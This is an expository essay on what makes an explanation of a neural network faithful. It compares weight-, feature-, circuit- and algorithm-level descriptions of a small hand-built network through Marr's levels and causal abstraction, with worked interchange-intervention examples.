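# Faithfulness and the level at which a neural network is described

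## Faithful explanations and four descriptions of one small network

An explanation of a neural network is faithful when it agrees with how the network actually produces its output. Checking this is complicated, even for a small network, because a single network has several true descriptions. It can be described as a list of numbers with rules for multiplying and adding them, as a device that picks out certain properties of its input, as a wiring diagram, and sometimes as a procedure that a person could write in three lines. These descriptions have different parts and different steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks through their internal computations as well as their inputs and outputs, use all of them.

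A network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and passes the sum through a fixed function. The multipliers in the sum are the network's weights. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every input. A neuron's output is its activation, which changes from input to input. A common choice for the fixed function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

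A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features in directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of a layer's activations, rather than in single neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation predict the property and that changing the activation change the network's behaviour accordingly. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. An algorithm, in this context, is a high-level procedure with named intermediate variables and a fixed rule for computing each one. An intervention sets a value in a network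 or an algorithm to one the experimenter chooses and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different things in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. They count any subspace of a layer's representation as a feature, but say that further evidence is needed to tell whether it means anything.

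Faithfulness owes its current sense largely to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* distinguished it from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". If developers train an add-on to produce explanations that resemble human-written ones, its texts will read well but may have no connection to the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and they think this may be the worst case. They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because they measure plausibility. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will be inaccurate somewhere. *Natural Language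 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its internal steps also match the network's. Explanatory faithfulness, the kind at issue here, is a much stronger requirement. It is also harder to define, because someone has to specify what the network's steps are.

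### A network that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It uses a task from psychology, a version of which David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the subject has to decide whether that relation is the same for both pairs. The correct answer is "yes" for two identical diamonds next to two identical faces, and also for two unlike shapes next to two unlike faces. It is "no" if one pair matches and the other doesn't. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have so far not shown that they can.

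The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of them 0 or 1. The first pair is x₁ and x₂, and the second is x₃ and x₄. The network also has two hidden layers of four neurons each, labelled here as h₁ to h₄ and g₁ to g₄, and a single output y, for a total of thirteen variables. The weights were set by hand. In the three matrices below, each column holds the weights that lead into one neuron.

```
W₁     h₁  h₂  h₃  h₄       W₂     g₁  g₂  g₃  g₄       W₃       y
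x₁      1  −1   0   0       h₁      1  −1   1   0       g₁       1
x₂     −1   1   0   0       h₂      1  −1   1   0       g₂       1
x₃      0   0   1  −1       h₃     −1   1   0   1       g₃   −0.99
x₄      0   0  −1   1       h₄     −1   1   0   1       g₄   −0.99
```

Every neuron after the inputs, including the output, applies ReLU to its sum. An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

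In the first hidden layer, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At most one of these is above zero, and they add up to p = |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way, h₃ and h₄ add up to q = |x₃ − x₄|. So p is 1 if the first pair of inputs differs and 0 if it matches, and q does the same for the second pair.

The second hidden layer receives only these sums. Its values are g₁ = ReLU(p − q), g₂ = ReLU(q − p), g₃ = p and g₄ = q. The first two add up to |p − q|, and the output is therefore

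y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

There are sixteen possible inputs, and they fall into four cases of four inputs each.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | yes |

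The minus signs in W₃ are essential. With +0.99 in their place, the last row would come out at 1.98 and the answer would be "no", so the network would accept only two matching pairs. Geiger's tutorial notebook, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, builds a larger version of the same network with −0.999999 in those places. Its objects are lists of arbitrary numbers, so two mismatched pairs can differ by unequal amounts, and the subtraction corrects for this. If p were 0.7 and q were 0.2, then |p − q| would be 0.5 and would wrongly count as a "no". Subtracting 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 brings the sum below zero.

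### The same network, described four times

The first description is the weights. Its parts are 36 numbers, 12 of them zero, and its steps are multiplying, adding and cutting off at zero. Nothing in it is wrong or missing, so one can use it to compute the output for any input, including inputs outside the task such as 0.7, and for any damage to any neuron. But it doesn't mention pairs or sameness. Someone who had only the matrices would have to do the derivation above to find out what the network is for, and nobody can do that by hand for a network with billions of weights.

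At the level of features, the network represents two properties of its input, "first pair differs" and "second pair differs". In the first hidden layer, no single neuron represents either property. For the first pair, h₁ is above zero only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ is above zero only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so the feature is the direction that adds h₁ and h₂. In the next layer, a single neuron, g₃, represents this feature, and its value is p.

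The feature also passes the causal half of Barez and colleagues' test. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs, the second matches, and the output is 0.01, a "no". Setting h₁ and h₂ to zero makes the first pair register as matching, and the output falls to 0, a "yes". The two features don't describe how the network combines them.

A circuit adds that information. Here it starts with two separate branches, one from x₁ and x₂ into h₁ and h₂, and the other from x₃ and x₄ into h₃ and h₄. The branches meet at g₁ and g₂, which together measure how far apart p and q are, while g₃ and g₄ carry p and q forward unchanged so that the output neuron can subtract them.

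A smaller circuit is also possible. Much research looks for a minimal set of components that can reproduce a behaviour, and by this standard g₃ and g₄ should be removed. Without them the output is ReLU(|p − q|), which is 0, 1, 1, 0 over the four cases and gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. Removing any other hidden neuron makes at least one answer wrong. Eleven of the thirteen nodes are therefore enough to get the answers right, but the two omitted neurons are the reason the intact network outputs 0.01 rather than 1. Which circuit is the better explanation depends on whether the aim is to explain the answer "no" or the exact output of 0.01.

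The last description is the algorithm, which compares the first two inputs, compares the second two, then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard write it with seven variables: the four inputs, B₁ and B₂ for the two comparisons (1 for "same", 0 for "different"), and C for the answer. They then say where each variable is in the network. B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal, and C is 1 when y is 0 or less. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

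An intervention shows that the algorithm matches more than the network's inputs and outputs. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so the answer is "no". If we force B₁ to 0, the last comparison is between two equal values, and the answer becomes "yes". The matching intervention in the network forces h₁ to 1 and leaves h₂ at 0. Then p and q are both 1, y is 0, and the answer is also "yes". The theory of causal abstraction turns this kind of agreement into a general definition.

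All four descriptions are true of the network on its sixteen inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes neuron-, feature- and circuit-level approaches as not mutually exclusive, since they capture the computation at different scales and in different forms. That is fair, but it understates the differences. Between the first hidden layer and the output, the algorithm makes one comparison. In the circuit description, two neurons measure a gap, two others pass values along, and a fifth subtracts. The weights description consists of twenty multiplications, some additions and five cut-offs. The feature description doesn't cover this part of the computation.

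Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, and ask when a transparent algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of those facts. We can use the small network to split this into two questions.

Can an explanation be faithful without a stated level of description, meaning a choice of the parts and variables it is about? Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to "the" reasoning process of a model, as if there were one, though they also ask what such a process is and how to compare two of them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that the choice of variables fixes the level, and that it can range from one variable for every neuron to a single variable for the whole model. For the small network, the single-variable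 description is a list of the sixteen inputs with their answers. It always gives the network's answer and includes no inner steps that could be wrong, so a standard of faithfulness that doesn't specify a level gives little reason to call it unfaithful.

Stricter definitions of faithfulness tend to assume a level of description implicitly. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) quote one that requires the intermediate values in the explanation to closely match the network's activations at each layer. The three-comparison algorithm doesn't meet this definition as it stands, because it has no intermediate values for the second hidden layer. But Gauderis and colleagues also note that the number of layers is an implementation choice, and that the boundaries between layers need not match those between intelligible units of computation.

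The other question is whether explanations that disagree about parts and steps can all be faithful. Sun and Toneva hold that interpretations cannot be unique, because a different choice of variables yields a different one. The choice seems to matter even in the small network, where all four descriptions follow from the same 36 weights. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The full network and the one without g₃ and g₄ give the same answer to all sixteen inputs. If a reasoning process is a sequence of arithmetical steps, the two networks use different processes and the assumption is false, but if it is three comparisons, they use the same process and this example does not contradict the assumption.

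## Marr's levels and where weights, features and circuits fall

"Twenty multiplications" and "three comparisons" can both be true of the small network if they answer different questions about it. The best-known way of separating such questions comes from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s. Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical device that carries out those steps.

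Marr's own example was a supermarket cash register, which adds. To explain why it adds rather than multiplies, Marr looked at what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods shouldn't matter, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr argued that together these conditions pick out addition, whatever notation the register uses for numbers. If it uses decimal digits, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry, but that procedure doesn't work for Roman numerals. The choice of notation and procedure belongs to the second level. At the third level, the same procedure can run on gears, on transistors or in the head of a child with a pencil.

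The three-level version dates from 1982. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, described four "nearly independent" levels. A few months later, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gave examples of each. The lowest level consists of components such as transistors, neurons and synapses. The next consists of mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories, followed by algorithms and then the theory of the computation. Marr illustrated the upper levels with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Its mathematics is the same however one calculates it, but the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, which is serial, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use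 a parallel optical method.

Poggio later recalled that he and Werner Reichardt had described the fly's visual system in terms of cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour, and that in the discussions behind the 1976 paper Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The small network shows why the change matters. Its behaviour is a list of sixteen answers, and that list also fits the rule "answer yes if the number of 1s is even", because a matching pair contains no 1s or two of them and a mismatched pair contains exactly one. The task, however, is about sameness. If the objects came in three kinds, pairs could still be compared, but the rule about counting 1s would no longer apply.

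### Different questions and different parts

Marr's levels differ from levels of composition, in which a whole system sits above its parts. Philosophers who study mechanisms use "level" in the compositional sense. For them a mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and organisation produce some phenomenon. Carl Craver, one of the main writers on the subject, puts a thing at a lower level than a mechanism if it is one of that mechanism's working parts. For example, when a mouse learns its way through a maze, its hippocampus is one of the parts involved, the hippocampus has neurons as parts, and the neurons have receptor molecules as parts.

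The small network has levels of composition too. The neuron h₁ is part of the branch of h₁ and h₂, the branch is part of the first hidden layer, and the layer is part of the network. Marr's questions apply to each of these parts. The branch, for example, measures |x₁ − x₂|, because the task depends on whether the first pair differs. It subtracts in both directions and cuts off negative results, which leaves two numbers for the next layer to add. The weights 1 and −1 and the ReLU function implement this. These three answers address different questions about the same two neurons, whereas moving from the network to the branch changes the part under study.

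Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe levels of physical organisation and levels of explanation as orthogonal. They distinguish both from levels of abstraction, which differ in how much detail a description leaves out. A researcher working at the implementation level still has to choose between neurons, circuits and larger modules, and Vilas and colleagues complain that people often make this choice by following earlier studies. The choice matters because an explanation in terms of single neurons will miss a feature spread over several of them, as in the first hidden layer of the small network.

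### Placing the descriptions of a network

Everyone agrees that an algorithm such as the three comparisons belongs to Marr's middle level. There is less agreement about the rest.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) want interpretability researchers to state which level each of their claims is about. Their example is a language model that completes sentences grammatically. The claim that it can do this is at the computational level. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks a matching verb is about the algorithm. The claim that certain neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural is about implementation. They also count weights, attention heads, layers and circuits as implementation, but they put work with sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split activations into a large set of candidate features, at the level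 of algorithm and representation. Vilas and colleagues agree about circuits, but they treat the move from neurons to directions as a change of abstraction within the implementation level. The two frameworks therefore put a feature understood as a direction at different levels.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put multiplication by the weights at the implementation level, together with the chips that perform it. One could instead reserve "implementation" for chips and memory. One reason to do so is that some facts about a network depend on the machine alone. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the small network's output of 0.01 comes out as 0.010000000000000009 because a computer can't store 0.99 exactly in binary, and studying the weights would not explain the final 9. But if implementation means only the machine,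 then the trained network is itself an algorithm, a list of arithmetical steps that any suitable machine can run. "Twenty multiplications" and "three comparisons" then both belong to the middle level and differ in how detailed they are. A similar question arises for networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where an account based on an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is meant to cover several more detailed algorithms.

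Part of the disagreement comes from the words "feature" and "circuit", which each cover two kinds of claim. It is a fact about activations that h₁ + h₂ equals 1 on certain inputs, but saying that this sum represents "first pair differs" is a claim about representation and needs more support. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information for its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent, so that planting the pattern on an input without the property makes the network treat that input as having it. The sum h₁ + h₂ meets all three conditions, and the earlier intervention that forced h₁ to 1 showed that it meets the third.

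Claims about circuits divide in the same way. Removing g₁ and finding that some answers change shows that the component matters, while reporting that g₁ measures how far p exceeds q describes a step in the algorithm. Vilas and colleagues find that many studies only locate a component that matters and present it as a mechanism, although what the component does remains unknown.

Circuits fit more naturally into Marr's earlier version with four levels, because the branch made up of h₁ and h₂ is a mechanism in the same sense as an adder. Vilas and colleagues bring back a level of this kind as "primitives", the basic operations from which a system can build its algorithms. Their example is a language model that recalls facts. The computational problem is to take a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", and return the missing item, Paris. The algorithm raises the scores of everything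 associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, combines the scores, and picks the highest. The primitive is a memory of paired vectors, in which one vector of each pair detects a pattern and the other outputs the associated information. The implementation is in particular layers of the model. A circuit diagram with a stated job for each part covers the primitives and the implementation, and perhaps some of the algorithm.

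### Whether the stages have to match the layers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use Marr's levels to say what kind of property faithfulness is. They observe that a network can handle new inputs only if training has given it some internal structure, and they take structure to be whatever makes a shorter description possible. They call the ideal explanation in terms of this structure the "ur-explanation". An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Nobody has direct access to the ur-explanation, so they also offer a usable definition, which measures how closely an explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer.

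They call this an algorithmic-level property because it concerns steps as well as outputs. They therefore conclude that the stages of an explanation should match the layers of the model and be "locatable".

The premise is sound, but the definition doesn't fit it. They note that every network has a trivial explanation, the complete record of its calculation on a given input. They assign this record to the implementation level and think it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. But it matches the activations at every layer exactly, so by their definition no explanation could be more faithful. Any fault in it must therefore be something other than unfaithfulness, and their definition of faithfulness isn't specific to algorithms.

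The three comparisons do worse, although they are the better explanation. They have no values for the second hidden layer, and they can't reproduce the activations even in the first, where the algorithm does have variables. B₁ is 0 whenever the first pair differs, but the neurons h₁ and h₂ are then at 1 and 0 if x₁ is the larger input, and at 0 and 1 if x₂ is. No rule that uses B₁ alone can return both results, and returning 0.5 for each neuron would always be off by 0.5. However, h₁ and h₂ always determine B₁. An algorithm leaves out detail, so one can work out its variables from the activations but generally can't recover the activations from its variables. A definition of faithfulness for algorithms therefore has to specify whether activations are translated into variables or variables into activations.

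The requirement about layers also conflicts with Gauderis and colleagues' point that the number of layers is an implementation choice. Suppose someone inserts a layer of four neurons after the first hidden layer, and each neuron copies one of the values h₁ to h₄. The copies are exact because these values are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The new network makes the same three comparisons in the same order, yet an explanation that matched the old network layer by layer now has one stage too few. It would be odd if a layer that only copies values could make a correct account of a network's reasoning incorrect. Vilas and colleagues avoid the problem by letting researchers divide a trained network into parts other than the ones its designers intended.

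The demand that steps be locatable seems worth keeping. If a step has no place in the network, no experiment can interfere with it, and the explanation may only happen to fit the network's answers. But it is enough that every step has a place and that the places follow the order in which the network computes, as they do in the three comparisons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations meet the conditions for representation, it would likewise be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. This is a fair reason to trust an explanation that predicts well, but it doesn't show that the ur-explanation is unique, because two explanations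 with different steps could both predict well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision someone needs and which concepts they already have. This is compatible with a unique ur-explanation only if all the useful explanations are simplified versions of it.

### How far the levels constrain one another

Marr called the levels loosely related, and that independence is much of the scheme's appeal. Ron McClamrock's *Marr's Three Levels* (1990) compares it to classical genetics, which predicts how traits spread through a population without any knowledge of DNA. For McClamrock, the higher-level explanation would hold whatever physical form a process took, and it matters little whether the process actually exists in several forms.

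Vilas and colleagues and He and colleagues, however, stress that findings at one level narrow the possibilities at the others. This is consistent with Marr's view that the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms. The questions at each level are separate, even though their answers depend on one another. In the small network, a single ReLU neuron can't compute |x₁ − x₂|, because it can respond to a difference in one direction only. Any algorithm that compares the inputs in a pair therefore needs at least two such neurons for each pair. Knowing the task also narrows the possibilities at the lower levels. The neuron h₁ alone responds to only half of the mismatches, but someone who knows that the task is about pairs will think of adding h₁ and h₂.

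Their evidence that this helps in practice comes mostly from neuroscience. He et al. cite research on how people locate sounds. Behavioural experiments in the 1930s established that listeners rely on the tiny difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 this led Lloyd Jeffress to a theory of how an array of nerve cells could measure the difference, and decades of anatomical and physiological work followed. For neural networks, Vilas et al. point to attempts to edit facts in language models. Researchers had located factual information in certain middle layers, but this turned out not to show where an edit would work. Vilas et al. suggest that a step-by-step algorithm for recall might have described the role of these layers more accurately. That is plausible, but they don't report anyone having tried it.

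According to He et al., the neuroscientist György Buzsáki objects to starting from the top. Buzsáki argues that terms such as "memory" come from everyday psychology, and that researchers who begin with them may look in the brain for things that aren't there. Buzsáki would rather begin with the hardware and ask what it could do. Similarly, a researcher who sets out to find a language model's "deception algorithm" has already assumed that deception is one thing with one algorithm.

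### The dispute over connectionism

Psychologists had a version of this argument about neural networks in 1985. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a model of human memory in which different memories are stored in the same connections rather than in separate places. Such models, built from many simple connected units, are called connectionist. Donald Broadbent criticised the proposal in *A question of levels* (1985). According to Rumelhart and McClelland's reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), Broadbent granted that memories are probably distributed in this way but considered this a matter of implementation. By their account, he thought psychological theory is properly about the computational level, so psychological evidence was irrelevant to whether memories are distributed.

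Rumelhart and McClelland thought Broadbent was wrong on both counts. They placed their model at the level of algorithm and representation, which he had passed over. Behaviour can provide evidence about this level because different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in different ways. In Marr's research on vision, for example, behavioural evidence convinced him that the brain does not use his first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, although the computational theory behind it stayed the same.

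Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), pointed out that nobody specifies the values of the hidden units in a learning network, so there is no reason to expect them to follow an algorithm that a person would write down. He held that the exact laws of such a system concern the activity of its units, and that descriptions in terms of symbols and rules are only approximately true of it, as Newtonian mechanics is of a world that obeys quantum mechanics. This is a stronger claim than Rumelhart and McClelland needed. A computer that implements a program follows it exactly, so a network that follows symbolic rules only roughly doesn't implement them in the usual sense.

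The small network can illustrate this, even though a person set its weights. Its three comparisons are exact on its sixteen inputs, but not when the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1. For example, on the input 1, 0, 0.004, 0, both pairs differ, so the algorithm answers "yes". In the network, p is 1 and q is 0.004, so the output is 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004 = 0.00204, which is a "no". The same thing happens whenever both pairs differ but one difference is less than 1/199 of the other. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999999, as in Geiger's notebook, shrinks this fraction to about one in two million but doesn't remove the problem. Whether we call the algorithm approximately true of the network or exactly true on a restricted set of inputs, a claim that it is faithful is incomplete without the inputs it covers.

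Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) defended the symbolic view by arguing that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system of symbols explains this because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They argued that if a network's representations have parts of this kind, it implements a symbolic system, and if they don't, it leaves systematicity unexplained. The two branches of the small network illustrate this argument. Setting all the weights into h₃ and h₄ to zero leaves a network that can detect a mismatch in the first pair but not in the second, whereas a program with a single rule for comparing pairs would apply it to both.

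Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assumed that connectionists do without structured representations, since many had tried to build them into networks. They concluded that structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. Their reply weakens the charge that networks can't explain systematic thought, but it doesn't settle whether a network with structured representations follows symbolic rules exactly. One can find that out only by examining the network.

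Marr's levels settle part of the dispute. A theory of how memories are represented answers the question "how", so Broadbent had no grounds for dismissing it as implementation. By the same reasoning, an account of the small network's weights doesn't compete with the three comparisons. But the levels sort explanations by the question they answer, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose someone explains the small network as comparing x₁ with x₃, comparing x₂ with x₄, and then comparing the results. This procedure also gives "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so it is right on all sixteen inputs. The explanation is at the algorithmic level, but it is false of this network. On the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0, every hidden neuron is at 0, although x₁ and x₃ match in the first case and differ in the second. Nothing after the input layer records whether they match, so the result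 of that comparison can't affect the answer.

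## Causal abstraction as a definition of faithfulness between levels

Causal abstraction is a general way to distinguish the false algorithm, which compares x₁ with x₃, from the three comparisons the network makes. A researcher treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, specifies which network states correspond to which values in the algorithm, and checks whether interventions on the two have matching effects.

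Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked out when two causal models can describe the same system at different levels of detail. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, added stricter definitions of this relation, including the one that most work on neural networks starts from. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues then extended the theory to networks in which several variables share the same neurons.

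### Two routes to the same state

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from others. The small network and the three-comparison algorithm are both causal models. Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the algorithm (the high-level model). Run(L) is the full list of L's values after every rule has been applied in order, which here is thirteen numbers.

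A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. Forcing a neuron to a chosen value is a hard intervention, and so is giving the network an input, which fixes the variables x₁ through x₄. L_i is the network after intervention i.

Two maps connect the models. The alignment map τ turns a full state of the network into a full state of the algorithm, and the intervention map ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

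τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both must produce the same state, including the intermediate variables.

The earlier intervention on the input 1, 1, 1, 0, which forced h₁ to 1, meets this condition. The map τ translates the network's final state into B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1. The map ω translates the intervention into "set B₁ to 0", and the algorithm ends with the same three values under that intervention.

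τ maps activations to variables, so it can discard detail, which matching an explanation to the network layer by layer didn't allow. Every intervention on the algorithm must also have at least one counterpart in the network, so the algorithm's steps must still be locatable there.

Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol to show how a higher-level model can fail to be an exact transformation of a lower-level one. Researchers once took total cholesterol to be a cause of heart disease, but trials that changed it through diet gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and according to the medical consensus they cite, LDL raises the risk while HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the risk. Although total cholesterol is a real quantity, a model that uses it in place of LDL and HDL can't be an exact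 transformation of the true model, because raising the total has no single effect.

### Grouping neurons into variables

The definition of an exact transformation places few constraints on τ. Constructive abstraction restricts τ by giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a separate rule for computing its value from the values in that group. Low-level variables that correspond to no high-level variable go into a leftover group. Beckers and Halpern considered this the cleanest of their notions of abstraction and arguably the easiest to use, although they expected weaker ones to suit some applications better.

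The alignment given earlier for the small network has this form, with h₁ and h₂ as the group for B₁, h₃ and h₄ as the group for B₂, and the second hidden layer left over. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such alignment breaks down into three operations. In this network, the first operation drops g₁ to g₄ and connects the first hidden layer directly to the output. The second merges h₁ and h₂ into one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and does the same for h₃ and h₄. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different". An extra layer that only copies its input would join the leftover group, and the three comparisons would still be a correct account.

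The rule that B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal can fail when we intervene on those neurons. Suppose we force both to 1 while the second pair matches. Their values are equal, so the algorithm has two matching pairs and answers "yes". But in the network, p is 2 and q is 0, so y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no".

No input can produce the state 1, 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are never both positive. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let the rules be partial, so we can leave this state without a translation. Beckers and Halpern required rules that cover every value, and no such rule exists for this network if the neurons may take any value. With h₁ at 0.001 and h₂ at 0, the network answers "no" whether or not the second pair matches, and the algorithm can't do that with either value of B₁. The three comparisons are an exact account of the network only if interventions keep the first hidden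 layer in states that real inputs produce.

### Swapping in values from another input

An interchange intervention stays within those states by construction. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the values of some neurons, then runs it on another input, the base, with those neurons set to the recorded values. Many researchers call this activation patching. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares its answer with the network's.

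Let the base be 1, 1, 1, 0 and the source 0, 0, 1, 1. On the base, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so both the network and the algorithm answer "no". In the network, we replace the base values of h₃ and h₄, 1 and 0, with their source values, both 0. Then q drops from 1 to 0, y drops from 0.01 to 0, and the network's answer becomes "yes". In the algorithm, we replace B₂'s base value of 0 with its source value of 1. Both comparisons now give "same", so the algorithm's answer also becomes "yes".

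The sixteen inputs give 256 pairs of base and source for each of the two groups. The algorithm predicts the network's answer for all of them, because the first hidden layer affects the output only through p and q, and a swap replaces one of these with its value on the source input.

The same experiment can refute a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ carry the value of x₁. The network would then store x₁, compare the stored value with x₂, compare x₃ with x₄, and finally compare the two results. This algorithm also gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. The base 1, 1, 0, 0 and the source 0, 0, 0, 0 both get the answer "yes". If we replace the stored value with the source's, the algorithm compares 0 with the base's x₂, which is 1. Only the first pair now mismatches, so the algorithm answers "no". In the network, h₁ and h₂ are 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing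 and the answer is still "yes".

The hypothesis fails because no rule could determine the value of x₁ from the first two neurons, which are in the same state whether x₁ and x₂ are both 0 or both 1.

### Partial agreement

Exact agreement is rare in trained networks, so researchers measure how closely an algorithm matches the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For the small network, we can compute IIA exactly over all 256 combinations of base and source.

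| Hypothesis | Same answer | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ together carry "first pair same" | 256 | 100% |
| h₁ alone carries "first pair same" | 176 | 69% |
| h₁ and h₂ together carry x₁ | 128 | 50% |

Half the answers in this task are "yes", so guessing would achieve 50%. The hypothesis about h₁ alone identifies the right variable but only part of its location. It does better than chance because h₁ detects one of the two kinds of mismatch.

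IIA, which compares only outputs and averages the results, is one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) proposed scoring an abstraction by its largest error over all interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave open how to compare two states, how often each intervention occurs, and how to summarise the results. They regard this freedom as an advantage, since someone concerned with safety may need perfect agreement on some inputs and care less about others.

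The freedom also makes an IIA figure hard to interpret by itself. If the small network's inputs are random numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the three comparisons have an IIA of about 99.3%, failing only where one pair's difference is tiny compared with the other's. Two random numbers are practically never equal, so the algorithm always finds two mismatches and answers "yes". A rule that ignored its input and always answered "yes" would also score 99.3%. The inputs with 0s and 1s are much more informative because the right answer for half of them is "no".

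### Why the activations usually need rotating

In the small network, each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons because a person set the weights that way. Training does not arrange the weights like this. When several variables share the same neurons, no division of the neurons into separate groups will match the algorithm, even if the network implements it.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate this with an even smaller network. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

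a = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and b = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The answer is "true" if a + b is more than 1.8. The sums for the four inputs are 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so the network is right on all four.

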